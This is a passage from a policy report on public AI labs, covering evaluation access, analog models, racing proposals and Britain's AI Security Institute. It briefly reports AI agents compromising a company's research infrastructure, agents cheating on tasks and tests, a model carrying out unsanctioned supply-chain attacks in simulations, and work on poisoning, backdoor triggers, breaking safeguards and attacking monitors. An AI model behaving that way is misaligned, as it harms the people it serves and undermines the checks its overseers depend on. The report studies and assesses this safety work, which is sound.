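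| Testing it with safeguards removed | How much could it help someone make a biological weapon if its refusals failed? | $300,000, mostly for experts' time |
| Inspecting its parameters and internal activity | Does it register that it is being tested when its written reasoning doesn't mention this? | Under $100 of chip time for a small model; $70,000 a month for a large one |
| Watching or altering its training | Which changes late in training make it less deceptive? | About $20,000 on small models; much more on a company's model |
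| Training a large model from scratch | Does a new design that is easier to interpret stay that way at the size of today's leading models? | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars |

On the question about security fixes, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. That kind of study needs only the ability to send requests to a model.

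For tests without safeguards, the company supplies a version of its model that it hasn't trained to refuse requests, or switches off the model's filters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Ten specialists at $1,500 a day each would cost $300,000 for 20 days.

Researchers can inspect a model without having a copy of its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run their analyses on the model indirectly and cannot copy its parameters. This protects the company's secrets, but the company can see what the researchers are looking for.

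### The case that access is enough

Evaluation is the clearest example of research that doesn't require a lab to train its own frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists expects a lab that experiments on existing models to need millions of dollars a year in compute, whereas training one industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. A lab that wants to know whether a company's model is dangerous also has to test that model, since it would learn little about it by building another, however good.

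A lab can work close to the frontier without anyone's permission by using open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, a gap in capability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, the lag was six to seven months. For research on how to read a model's internal activity, a model a few months behind the frontier is probably almost as useful as the newest one. An older model is much less useful for early warning, because a lab that waits for the open-weight version learns of a dangerous ability at about the same time as attackers get it.

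No company can take back a model that a lab has downloaded, but the lag would grow if developers stopped publishing new ones.

Many scientific questions do require training from scratch, but only on a small scale. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether removing dangerous biology from the training text keeps a model from learning it. It largely did, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, whereas a few hundred steps normally undo an open-weight model's safeguards. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering the text took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

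In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used models of the same size to test whether training on stories about evil AI makes models behave worse. They gave each model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31 percent, while adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up roughly 1 percent of the total, lowered it to 9 percent. Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

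Each of these runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly $250,000 at Amazon's 2025 list price. A public lab could do dozens a year for less than the cost of one frontier model, but it couldn't learn from them whether the same thing happens in a model hundreds of times larger.

### The analog-model proposal

One way to narrow that gap is to make companies supply better small models. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposed that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" with between 0.5 and 5 percent of the large model's parameters, a closely related design and the same training data. The company would train the analog to imitate the large model, a step known as distillation, and publish its weights under an open licence within one to three months of the large model's release.

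Upadhyay and colleagues, of the AI company Martian, present this as a cheap public good. Outsiders could develop safety methods on the analog, and the real model's developer could apply them to the real model. An existing open-weight model is a poorer substitute because it was trained differently and on different data.

They put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at about $93,000, which looks too low. That estimate allows for 5,700 chip-hours of initial training, about a quarter of what Tice and colleagues used to train a slightly smaller model on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Leading developers train on far more text. Meta, for example, used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. At Tice and colleagues' rate, training an analog on that much text would take some 630,000 chip-hours and cost nearly $8 million. That would still be a small part of a frontier model's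 budget, so the higher figure doesn't rule out the proposal.

Companies might object more to the requirement to use the same data, since an analog could reveal secret details of their training methods. The open licence would also let rivals build on the analog.

### Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

The proposal depends on safety methods carrying over from a small model to one 20 to 200 times larger. The experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite involve much smaller differences in size. In one, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters, then found a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity that stopped it from responding to the trigger. They translated the adjustment for models three and six times as large, where it cut the response from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. Another experiment transferred steering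 vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models, and that methods developed on analogs might then fail.

Later studies of models' internal workings are less encouraging. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tried to use one model's circuits, the parts that carry out a particular task, to locate the matching circuits in another. This worked best between models of the same family and similar size. Transfer from a small model to a large one, which a public lab would need, was often harder than the reverse. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested transfer between small models from different families and found an effect on the receiving model's output in only one pair, based on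 30 trials.

Some findings about training generalize better from small models to large ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included some malicious documents. Corrupting the largest model took almost the same number of these documents as corrupting the smallest, although the largest was trained on 20 times as much clean text. A trend across several sizes is better grounds for a prediction about larger models than a result at one size.

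Anthropic tried the findings of two experiments on commercial models, with different results. In one, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways in which a weak model could train a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance they could close. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. The Claude agents reached 97 percent in another five days, for about $18,000. But their best method brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic had tested only one idea on that model, and suspected that the agents had exploited peculiarities of the small models used in the experiment.

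In August Anthropic reported better results in fixing ten specific failures, including deception and flattery. Claude's fixes worked on tests it hadn't seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked on, though even the larger models were well short of the frontier.

Together, the results favour looking for causes in small models, repeating the experiment at several sizes, and checking the most promising findings on a frontier model. Only the last step depends on a company, and it may take days instead of months. The approach fails when a small model doesn't show the behaviour at all. For example, researchers can't learn much about models that behave well only during tests by studying a model too weak to notice that it is being tested.

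### The case for training

The most practical reason for a government to train its own model is that companies control access to theirs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a regulator called in after an accident as its typical example of an investigator with black-box access. The regulator can get more access only if the company cooperates. Access that companies grant voluntarily before release can also be brief. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

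A public frontier model would be a poor remedy for this because, as explained above, it is a different model. A legal right of access would address the problem directly and cost far less. Having its own model would protect a lab's other research if a company changed its mind about access, but so would running an open-weight model on the lab's own computers.

A better argument is that some behaviour appears only at scale. Outsiders can observe it in a company's finished model, but to find its cause they may need copies of the model saved at each stage of training and a record of the data. Charnock and colleagues list saved copies among the things a company could provide. It is much harder to ask a company to change one ingredient and retrain the model, because that could occupy its chips for weeks.

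In an experiment Anthropic reported in August, the company gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 fixes and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment without the early version, but a government that obtained one wouldn't have needed to train the model itself.

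A new architecture has no existing models to inspect, so a public lab interested in one would have to train its own. The Foundation for American Innovation essay explains that designs that are easy to interpret tend to be inefficient, and so unattractive to companies, because efficient models often pack several concepts into each artificial neuron. A public lab studying such designs could start with models costing thousands of dollars and increase the size only while the design kept its advantages, so most ideas would fail long before they became expensive.

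Hammond also wanted to confine hazardous experiments to isolated government data centres, and two incidents at OpenAI have made the danger more credible. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent the following week, and most of that capacity went to work on other models.

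Switching to other models made sense for a company with products to develop, but it means security rules can delay experiments that would show how dangerous a model is. A secure public site could give those experiments priority, and it could also combine a model that lacks safeguards with classified information. Neither requires the government to train the model, as long as the company hands over the weights. The case for a secure facility is therefore much stronger than the case for a public frontier model, and the two need separate budgets.

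### When AI does much of the research

A public lab used to need companies mainly for the models it studied, but it may now also need them for labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel to the report above. In October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

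At $2,400 a day, the bill for 240 working days is $576,000, probably more than a government would pay the researcher. Forty researchers would use $23 million a year at that rate, which could take up most of the budget of the National AI Laboratory's prototype. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the same work costs it less. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab are therefore more like donated staff than donated equipment.

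The money may still be well spent. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months with frontier agents. If government researchers gained as much, a lab of 60 could do the work of 100, which matters a great deal to an employer that struggles to hire. Anthropic's April experiment cost only $22 per hour of agent research, although its problem had a single score that a computer could check.

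Much research isn't like that. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference, which means running finished models. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also have to check for cheating, which Anthropic's monitor found in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts in the August study. A small public lab could generate far more results than its staff could check.

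Using a company's agents is particularly awkward for a lab that tests that company's models, because the agents' requests would send the secret test questions through the company's servers. For this work the lab could run an open-weight model on its own computers and accept weaker help. If agents' success had risen steadily from March to October, a lab using agents four months behind would complete about a third of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of nearly half. That gap is tolerable for writing tests, but it would put the lab at a disadvantage if it were competing with the companies.

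Automation also weakens one argument for a public lab. If a company can repair many ordinary alignment failures in 60 hours, it has less reason to leave them unfixed. Then the scarce resources are early versions of frontier models and chips for experiments, and companies have most of both.

### Which goals need what

Public researchers need to work with frontier models to evaluate them independently, but they don't have to train their own. They need deep access to each new model before its release, enough time to test it, and preferably a legal right to both. Tests that involve weapons or models without safeguards also need a secure site. Most alignment and interpretability research can use open-weight models, with occasional checks on a company's latest model. Open-weight models are usually enough for work on neglected languages and diseases too, where data and clinical trials are in short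 supply.

A lab studying alternatives to scaling does have to train its own models, starting with small ones. Only a design that had already worked in models of several sizes would justify a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and by then a company might be willing to share the cost.

The strongest case for a large public training run is that it would support open scientific study of frontier models. Companies could support much of this research by releasing their training records and saved copies of their models, but they have commercial reasons not to. If they refuse, scientists studying how abilities emerge at scale will need at least one large model whose data and every stage of training they can examine. A model that matched the frontier of a year or two earlier would serve them nearly as well as the best one available, and the lab could take its time training it.

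## Why not have the state race to build the most capable model?

A public model that is a year or two old may be good enough for science, but not for a government that wants the best AI for its economy or defence. Advocates of a public race to the frontier argue that countries should not depend on foreign suppliers, that companies cannot stop foreign spies from stealing dangerous models, and that voters should control such a powerful technology. The first argument became much stronger in June 2026, when an order from Washington led to a worldwide shutdown of the leading model.

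### The Fable 5 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company then disabled both models for everyone. The two models share the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and is meant for general use.

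The US administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Its order to block foreign access also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign connections would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

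The government eased the ban in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. Foreign users had lost the models for less than three weeks, but they now had reason to expect that Washington would see each new model first and might delay its release.

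### The case for racing

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote about the order within days. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) starts from two premises. The first is that the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over anyone with the second best. The second is that no ally can rely on the United States for access, because a volatile administration decides quickly and for domestic reasons. In Leicht's account, officials used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and barely considered the effect on allies. If both premises are true, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, and owning one is worth almost any sacrifice.

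The June order is better evidence for the second premise than for the first. It covered only two models, and users could go back to Anthropic's slightly older Opus models. They lost the advantage of the best model over the next best for a few weeks, which is too short a time to show whether that advantage is decisive.

The argument about security applies even in the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep determined foreign states from stealing a model's weights. Brundage says AI data centres today are either big and insecure or small and secure. He wants governments and companies to urgently develop ones that are both big and secure, even if nobody ever builds a joint public project. A new public frontier model would be another model to steal, and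 a government can lend its spies, guards and testers to a private data centre without building one.

Supporters of democratic control point out that a few companies are making decisions that could affect everyone. Brundage argues that people who bear the risks of superhuman AI deserve a share of its benefits, and that neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its own national interest should develop the most dangerous systems. Most plans for a state to race would put such a government in charge. Bove recalls that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Even if elected officials should have the last word on such uses, a state-run lab would have had much more trouble refusing.

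### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier from outside the United States and China would cost about $500 billion over four years. No single country could pay for it or withstand American pressure, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The coalition would set up an organization much like a private AI company, funded mostly with public money. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company and keep its own bureaucracy out of the technical work.

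| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres using 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275bn–$300bn |
| Compensation for voters, industries and regions that might turn against the project | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | $25bn |
| Buying the useful half of the coalition's existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13bn |
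| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |
| Sum | $486bn–$511bn |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and that his numbers could be off by a lot, though he trusts the order of magnitude. Some of them are rather loose. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying each of them the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Another 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion, or about $3.3 million each per year, partly because the project could not offer them shares that might make them rich.

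The project would also depend on the United States, the country it was meant to protect the coalition from. More than half the money would go on data centres and the American chips inside them, and the US government could block the sale of those chips. Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield", a threat to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American industry needs. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. He calls this highly risky, because the coalition would be using its best bargaining power to protect the project instead of to secure access to American models. The project would need American AI agents too, at least until it had good ones of its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

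If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. Leicht estimates that the model would help for about three months, after which the project would have to produce the next one. The project would have few customers at first, and the coalition might have to push its own companies to use the model. Garicano and Grimm (2026), in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, responded to the same cut-off by arguing that protectionism and industrial policy would not fix Europe's problems.

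Leicht says his essay can be read as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that the idea is unworkable by spelling out what it requires. He ends closer to the second reading. In the real world, he writes, "none of this will happen", and countries will manage their dependence through access deals and investment. He still thinks a half-sized version would be worse than either the full plan or those deals, because it would cost a fortune without reaching the frontier. Europe's planned Future AI Lab has initial funding of just over €1 billion, about what Anthropic pays xAI each month to rent one computing cluster.

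### Trustworthy AI at a competitive scale

The Centre for Future Generations made a cheaper proposal in 2024 that combined research on neglected problems with competition at the frontier. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue in *CERN for AI* that Europe should not try to beat American companies at their current methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of secret improvements to their algorithms. They think companies mostly copy one another and take the easiest approach, which is unlikely to produce AI that people can trust. A public institution could try several approaches at once.

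The institution would run three to ten research programmes. One might combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, and another might build systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. Others could work on interpretability or on "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning and so behave more predictably. The institution could also train large models like those on the market, to use as components and to gain experience, as long as trustworthy AI remained its overall goal.

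Juijn and colleagues give three reasons why research on alternatives would need as much compute as a leading company has. Any promising method will probably have to be scaled up before it can compete, good researchers want to work where the chips are, and running several programmes in parallel takes more chips than running one. They propose 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, at no more than five sites. This would cost €31.5 billion over three years, within a range of €30 billion to €35 billion. The units account for €13 billion, buildings and cooling for €6.5 billion, connections between the chips for €5 billion, staff for €4.5 billion, and energy and other running costs for €2.5 billion.

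Juijn and colleagues plan for about as many staff as Leicht, at an average of €500,000 a year each. Leicht's engineers would cost nearly six times as much because he assumes that the project has to lure people away from American labs and buy out the shares they leave behind. Juijn and colleagues expect to attract staff with large amounts of compute and a mission people believe in. If both estimates are wrong by a similar factor, the true cost is somewhere in between, which is still far more than any government has offered its AI researchers.

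A second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), describes how the institution would work. It would follow the example of ARPA, the American research agency whose programme directors have wide freedom to choose and fund outside teams. Its directors would support open work in universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle sensitive research and combine the best results. A board of member countries would have the final say. One expert board would check that the work still served the mission, and another would advise on scaling and releasing models.

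The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to set it up as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form under EU law, with some industry funding. This would differ greatly from the original CERN, which has its own treaty and takes only public money. Each CERN member country also appoints a scientific and a political delegate to the governing council, according to the opinion piece in Science|Business.

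The plan tries to answer the objection that a public lab would duplicate companies' work. Its research programme is largely about alternatives to scaling, an area where the claim of neglect is among the better supported. But the plan justifies its size partly by the goal of having competitive models by 2026, and the usual way to build a competitive model is to use the methods companies already use. A director with 400,000 chips and impatient ministers would be constantly tempted to devote most of the chips to those methods. The earlier finding that most research on new designs can start with small models also weakens the case for buying so many chips at the start.

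One of the plan's co-authors no longer supports a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the frontier labs, according to the unsigned comment mentioned earlier. The commenter is also sceptical of strategies that rely on open models, because independent tests suggest that Chinese ones are falling further behind than their developers report.

### How much companies spend, and on what

Company spending has grown so much that the 2024 plan now looks small. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, puts the expected 2026 capital spending of the four largest American cloud and computing companies at $665 billion. By October, Amazon was planning to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together, that is as much as $740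 billion.

The Centre for Future Generations' whole proposed budget is roughly $37 billion, which Amazon alone would spend in two months. The four companies raised their spending plans by about twice that amount between spring and autumn. Leicht's project would spend an average of $125 billion a year, still less than any one of the four.

These comparisons make a public project look weaker than it would be. The companies' spending also covers computers that serve billions of customers, and a public lab could do without most of those for its first few years. Leicht therefore compares his project with a single major American AI lab. By that comparison, his project's 3 million chips might be enough, but the Centre for Future Generations' 400,000 probably would not be.

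Training may also need less compute than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

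A rough calculation shows how little hardware that takes. Suppose each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. One of the five proposed European sites, with 80,000 chips, would need

10^26 / (80,000 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. A government could certainly afford two weeks on one site. It could not repeat Anthropic's result that way, though, because it would not know Anthropic's algorithms. Companies find better algorithms by running huge numbers of experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of a public racer's chips would therefore go to rediscovering what companies already know, which is about as far from neglected research as a lab can get.

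Leicht would take a shortcut by hiring people who already know the methods. He calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage and expects it to become harder as labs limit which secrets each employee knows. So a government that started in 2028 might pay more for its researchers and learn less from them.

Kaplan's account should also make governments cautious about extrapolating costs. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run would cost 33 times as much after four years, and a project with a fixed budget would soon be unable to afford one. If algorithms continue to account for a growing share of progress, costs may grow more slowly, but a budget based on this year's methods may still pay for the wrong things.

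### Staying one or two steps behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Europe can get most of what it wants without reaching the frontier. Customers can switch between AI models by changing a setting, and cheap open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. When they wrote, a popular Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They expect most of the profit to go to chip suppliers and to organisations that learn to use AI well. For example, a tax office that uses AI to look for fraud still has to justify each decision legally and handle appeals, and a slightly more capable model doesn't help much with that.

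They therefore want a coalition of countries to fund a shared open-weight model one or two tiers below the best. The model would keep prices down and provide a fallback if foreign suppliers rationed access. Chinese developers show that this can be fairly cheap. Private investment in AI in China was $12.4 billion in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American figure, yet China's open-weight models were good enough to put pressure on prices.

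Leicht replies that a follower is useless in the situation that would justify having one. If Washington restricts access to the best models and those models are decisive, second place will not protect anyone, and followers will no longer be able to study the best models and imitate them. If access stays open, countries can import what they need.

The value of a domestic model that trails the frontier depends on which foreign models a country loses. If a government lost access to every American model for several months, a year-old domestic model would keep hospitals and tax offices running. It would have been much less useful in June 2026, when foreign users kept access to Anthropic's Opus models. Countries can also download existing open-weight models before a crisis, which costs almost nothing, so a domestic model of this kind is worth paying for only if they distrust the open-weight models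 or expect developers to stop releasing them.

### Would another racer leave less time for safety?

A state lab that joins the race can make it more dangerous even if its own staff are careful. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to test a model for longer or fix a fault before anyone overtakes it. A new competitor close behind shortens that time. In the race model discussed earlier, an extra team also increases the danger when teams cannot see how capable anyone is.

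Companies' own rules allow for this pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A well-funded government project might be at least as cautious as its competitors, but they would have to judge that from outside.

Leicht's hiring plan would add to the problem, since researchers hired from several American labs would bring those labs' methods together in one place. Other governments might also respond with their own projects. Anderson-Samways and Delaney write in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* that an overconfident claim that a state project is imminent could become self-fulfilling.

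However, if a public project bought 3 million chips, companies would get fewer in the short run, which might slow them down a little. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had become the main limit on AI growth. AI chips were on course to take 60 percent of those lines' output in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. The effect on companies would fade as high demand encouraged TSMC to build more factories.

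The closer a state project came to building the most capable model, the more it would shorten the time available for safety work. A project that stayed two years behind would hardly worry the leaders, but they would change their behaviour if it caught up, which is its purpose. A state lab that does research the market neglects can avoid most of this problem because it gains nothing from being first.

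### Merging the racers

Brundage's plan would combine existing competitors instead of adding another. A small group of companies and countries would begin by developing secure chips and data centres, since someone more reckless could steal any advance they made before these were in place. They would then pool their safety research, test one another's models, and agree on conditions for building more capable ones. They would combine their work on capabilities only after taking these steps. Finally, they would share the results with the world, often as weaker versions of the best model.

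Brundage argues that if a single project were far ahead, its developers could stop and solve a safety problem without losing the race, because a small group could not catch up even by skipping every precaution. Outside scientists could also study the internal workings of the most capable models on site or through special interfaces, which they mostly can't do now.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a US government project could use this freedom. It could set one list of dangerous capabilities that require a pause, without worrying that a less careful company would profit. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The technical teams would have to present a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) to a board of experts at four points: before training a model, after the main stage of training,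 before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development.

Brundage expects the merger to also speed up progress on capabilities, because the companies would pool their compute and secrets, and each has far less than half of the relevant compute and knows things the others don't. He calls this the most dangerous step, but suspects that even a fairly reckless version would be safer than today's competition. He also worries about bureaucracy, military use and the lack of trust between the United States and China. A member with a secret project of its own might use its vote to slow the others down.

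A merger within one country would leave the international race in place. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an American project would probably try to build human-level AI before the country's adversaries do, and warns that fear of being overtaken could lead it to accept more risk. She proposes one division to track rivals' progress and prepare for negotiations, and another to develop ways to verify that countries keep an agreement. The merger would buy more time for safety if it came with such an agreement.

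Few governments could merge the leading AI companies, most of which are American. The US government might be able to force a merger under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers disagree about how far this power goes. Europe, Canada and Australia have no comparable power over American companies. If they joined the race, they would add a competitor, so Brundage's reply to the safety objection does not help Leicht's project.

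### Buying the companies instead

A government can also take over an existing company, which gives it control without adding a competitor. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership in the United States. Leicht expects the US government to move toward "soft nationalisation" by buying shares in AI developers and tying them closely to its intelligence agencies.

Buying an existing lab would be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a majority stake would cost more than $480 billion, about as much as Leicht's whole project. The government would get working models, experienced staff and a business that expected $10.9 billion of revenue in one quarter, and it could sell the shares later. But the researchers could resign, and many could find another job within a week.

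State ownership would solve the problem of access. The state could give its scientists early versions of models, training records and time on the company's chips, which outsiders now get only with permission. But ownership would not make neglected research more profitable. A public owner that wanted more of it would have to accept lower profits, just as if it had paid a subsidy. Spending $480 billion to redirect a few hundred researchers would also be out of proportion, since the same sum would fund the proposed CAISI+ testing centre, at the top of its annual budget range, for about 3,000 years.

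A minority stake is cheaper but creates a conflict of interest. The government would earn more when the company sold more, but its regulators and testers might have good reasons to delay a release. Leicht sees a similar financial benefit in his project, because member countries would own a valuable company if it succeeded. He admits this would amount to a volatile and poorly diversified public investment fund.

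### How likely is a state-led project?

Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely the American government was to lead such an effort. In a three-hour online meeting, the participants made individual estimates, saw one another's reasons, and revised their numbers. The question was about the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model.

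On average, participants gave this a 34 percent chance, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. Policy experts gave 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent, and the discussion changed few minds.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government lab does the whole project | 4% |
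| Government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| Government legally compels one company | 3% |

The total is lower than the historical record would suggest. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave participants data on 35 American innovations, and the government had led 78 percent of the very large projects and 57 percent of technologies with both civilian and military uses. It had led only 23 percent of past advances in AI. Participants thought the government would want to draw on private talent and prefer to avoid coercion, which helps explain the low figures for a government lab and a takeover.

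Eleven people's guesses are weak evidence about what Washington will do in the 2030s, and they don't address what it should do. They do suggest that a state-run lab at the frontier is one of the less likely forms of state involvement. Participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control any government-led project. Supporters who want such a project for open safety research would have to accept nearly even odds that its results would be secret.

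## What have government labs achieved so far?

Governments have mostly not tried to build the most capable model, but several run or fund smaller AI labs. The main questions about each lab are what it has done that companies had not, what it cost, and whether anyone acted differently because of it. The hardest thing to establish is whether companies would have done the same work anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from what companies and private testers were already doing at the time. A long list of publications isn't enough to settle the question, and announcements of future research don't count as evidence.

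### Britain's testing institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the taskforce that Blair and Hague considered too small. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is a state-run lab.

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million), in the lower half of the range proposed for an enlarged American centre. The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October 2026 would pay for almost two more years at that rate. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

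The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. It has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. Under these arrangements, one of its teams attacks the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own AI agents, to find out what the monitors miss. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for its hacking tests only from 10 to 13 November. In October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

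By the end of 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. A company would have little wish to publicise some of its findings. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. In February it published an automated way to break through the safeguards of the best-defended models. In July it reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI or Anthropic could have done similar tests on its own models, but neither is well placed to attack a competitor's defences and publish the result.

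AISI's contribution to its joint projects is harder to judge. It worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the data-poisoning experiment described earlier, and with EleutherAI on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. Its partners might have done either project without it. AISI has since tested the same kind of filtering on open-weight protein models. The filtering was again effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

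The clearest example of a spillover is Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations that AISI released for anyone to use in 2024. Two years later, the American government's testing centre used it for part of its evaluation of a Chinese model, without having to pay for software that British taxpayers had funded. A company might also have released such a toolkit, but one that sells testing would have had a reason to keep the best parts to itself.

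The institute also funds alignment research by others. In February 2026 its Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. Some of that money comes from OpenAI, and a grant programme like this could exist without a government lab.

### The result from Zero Energy

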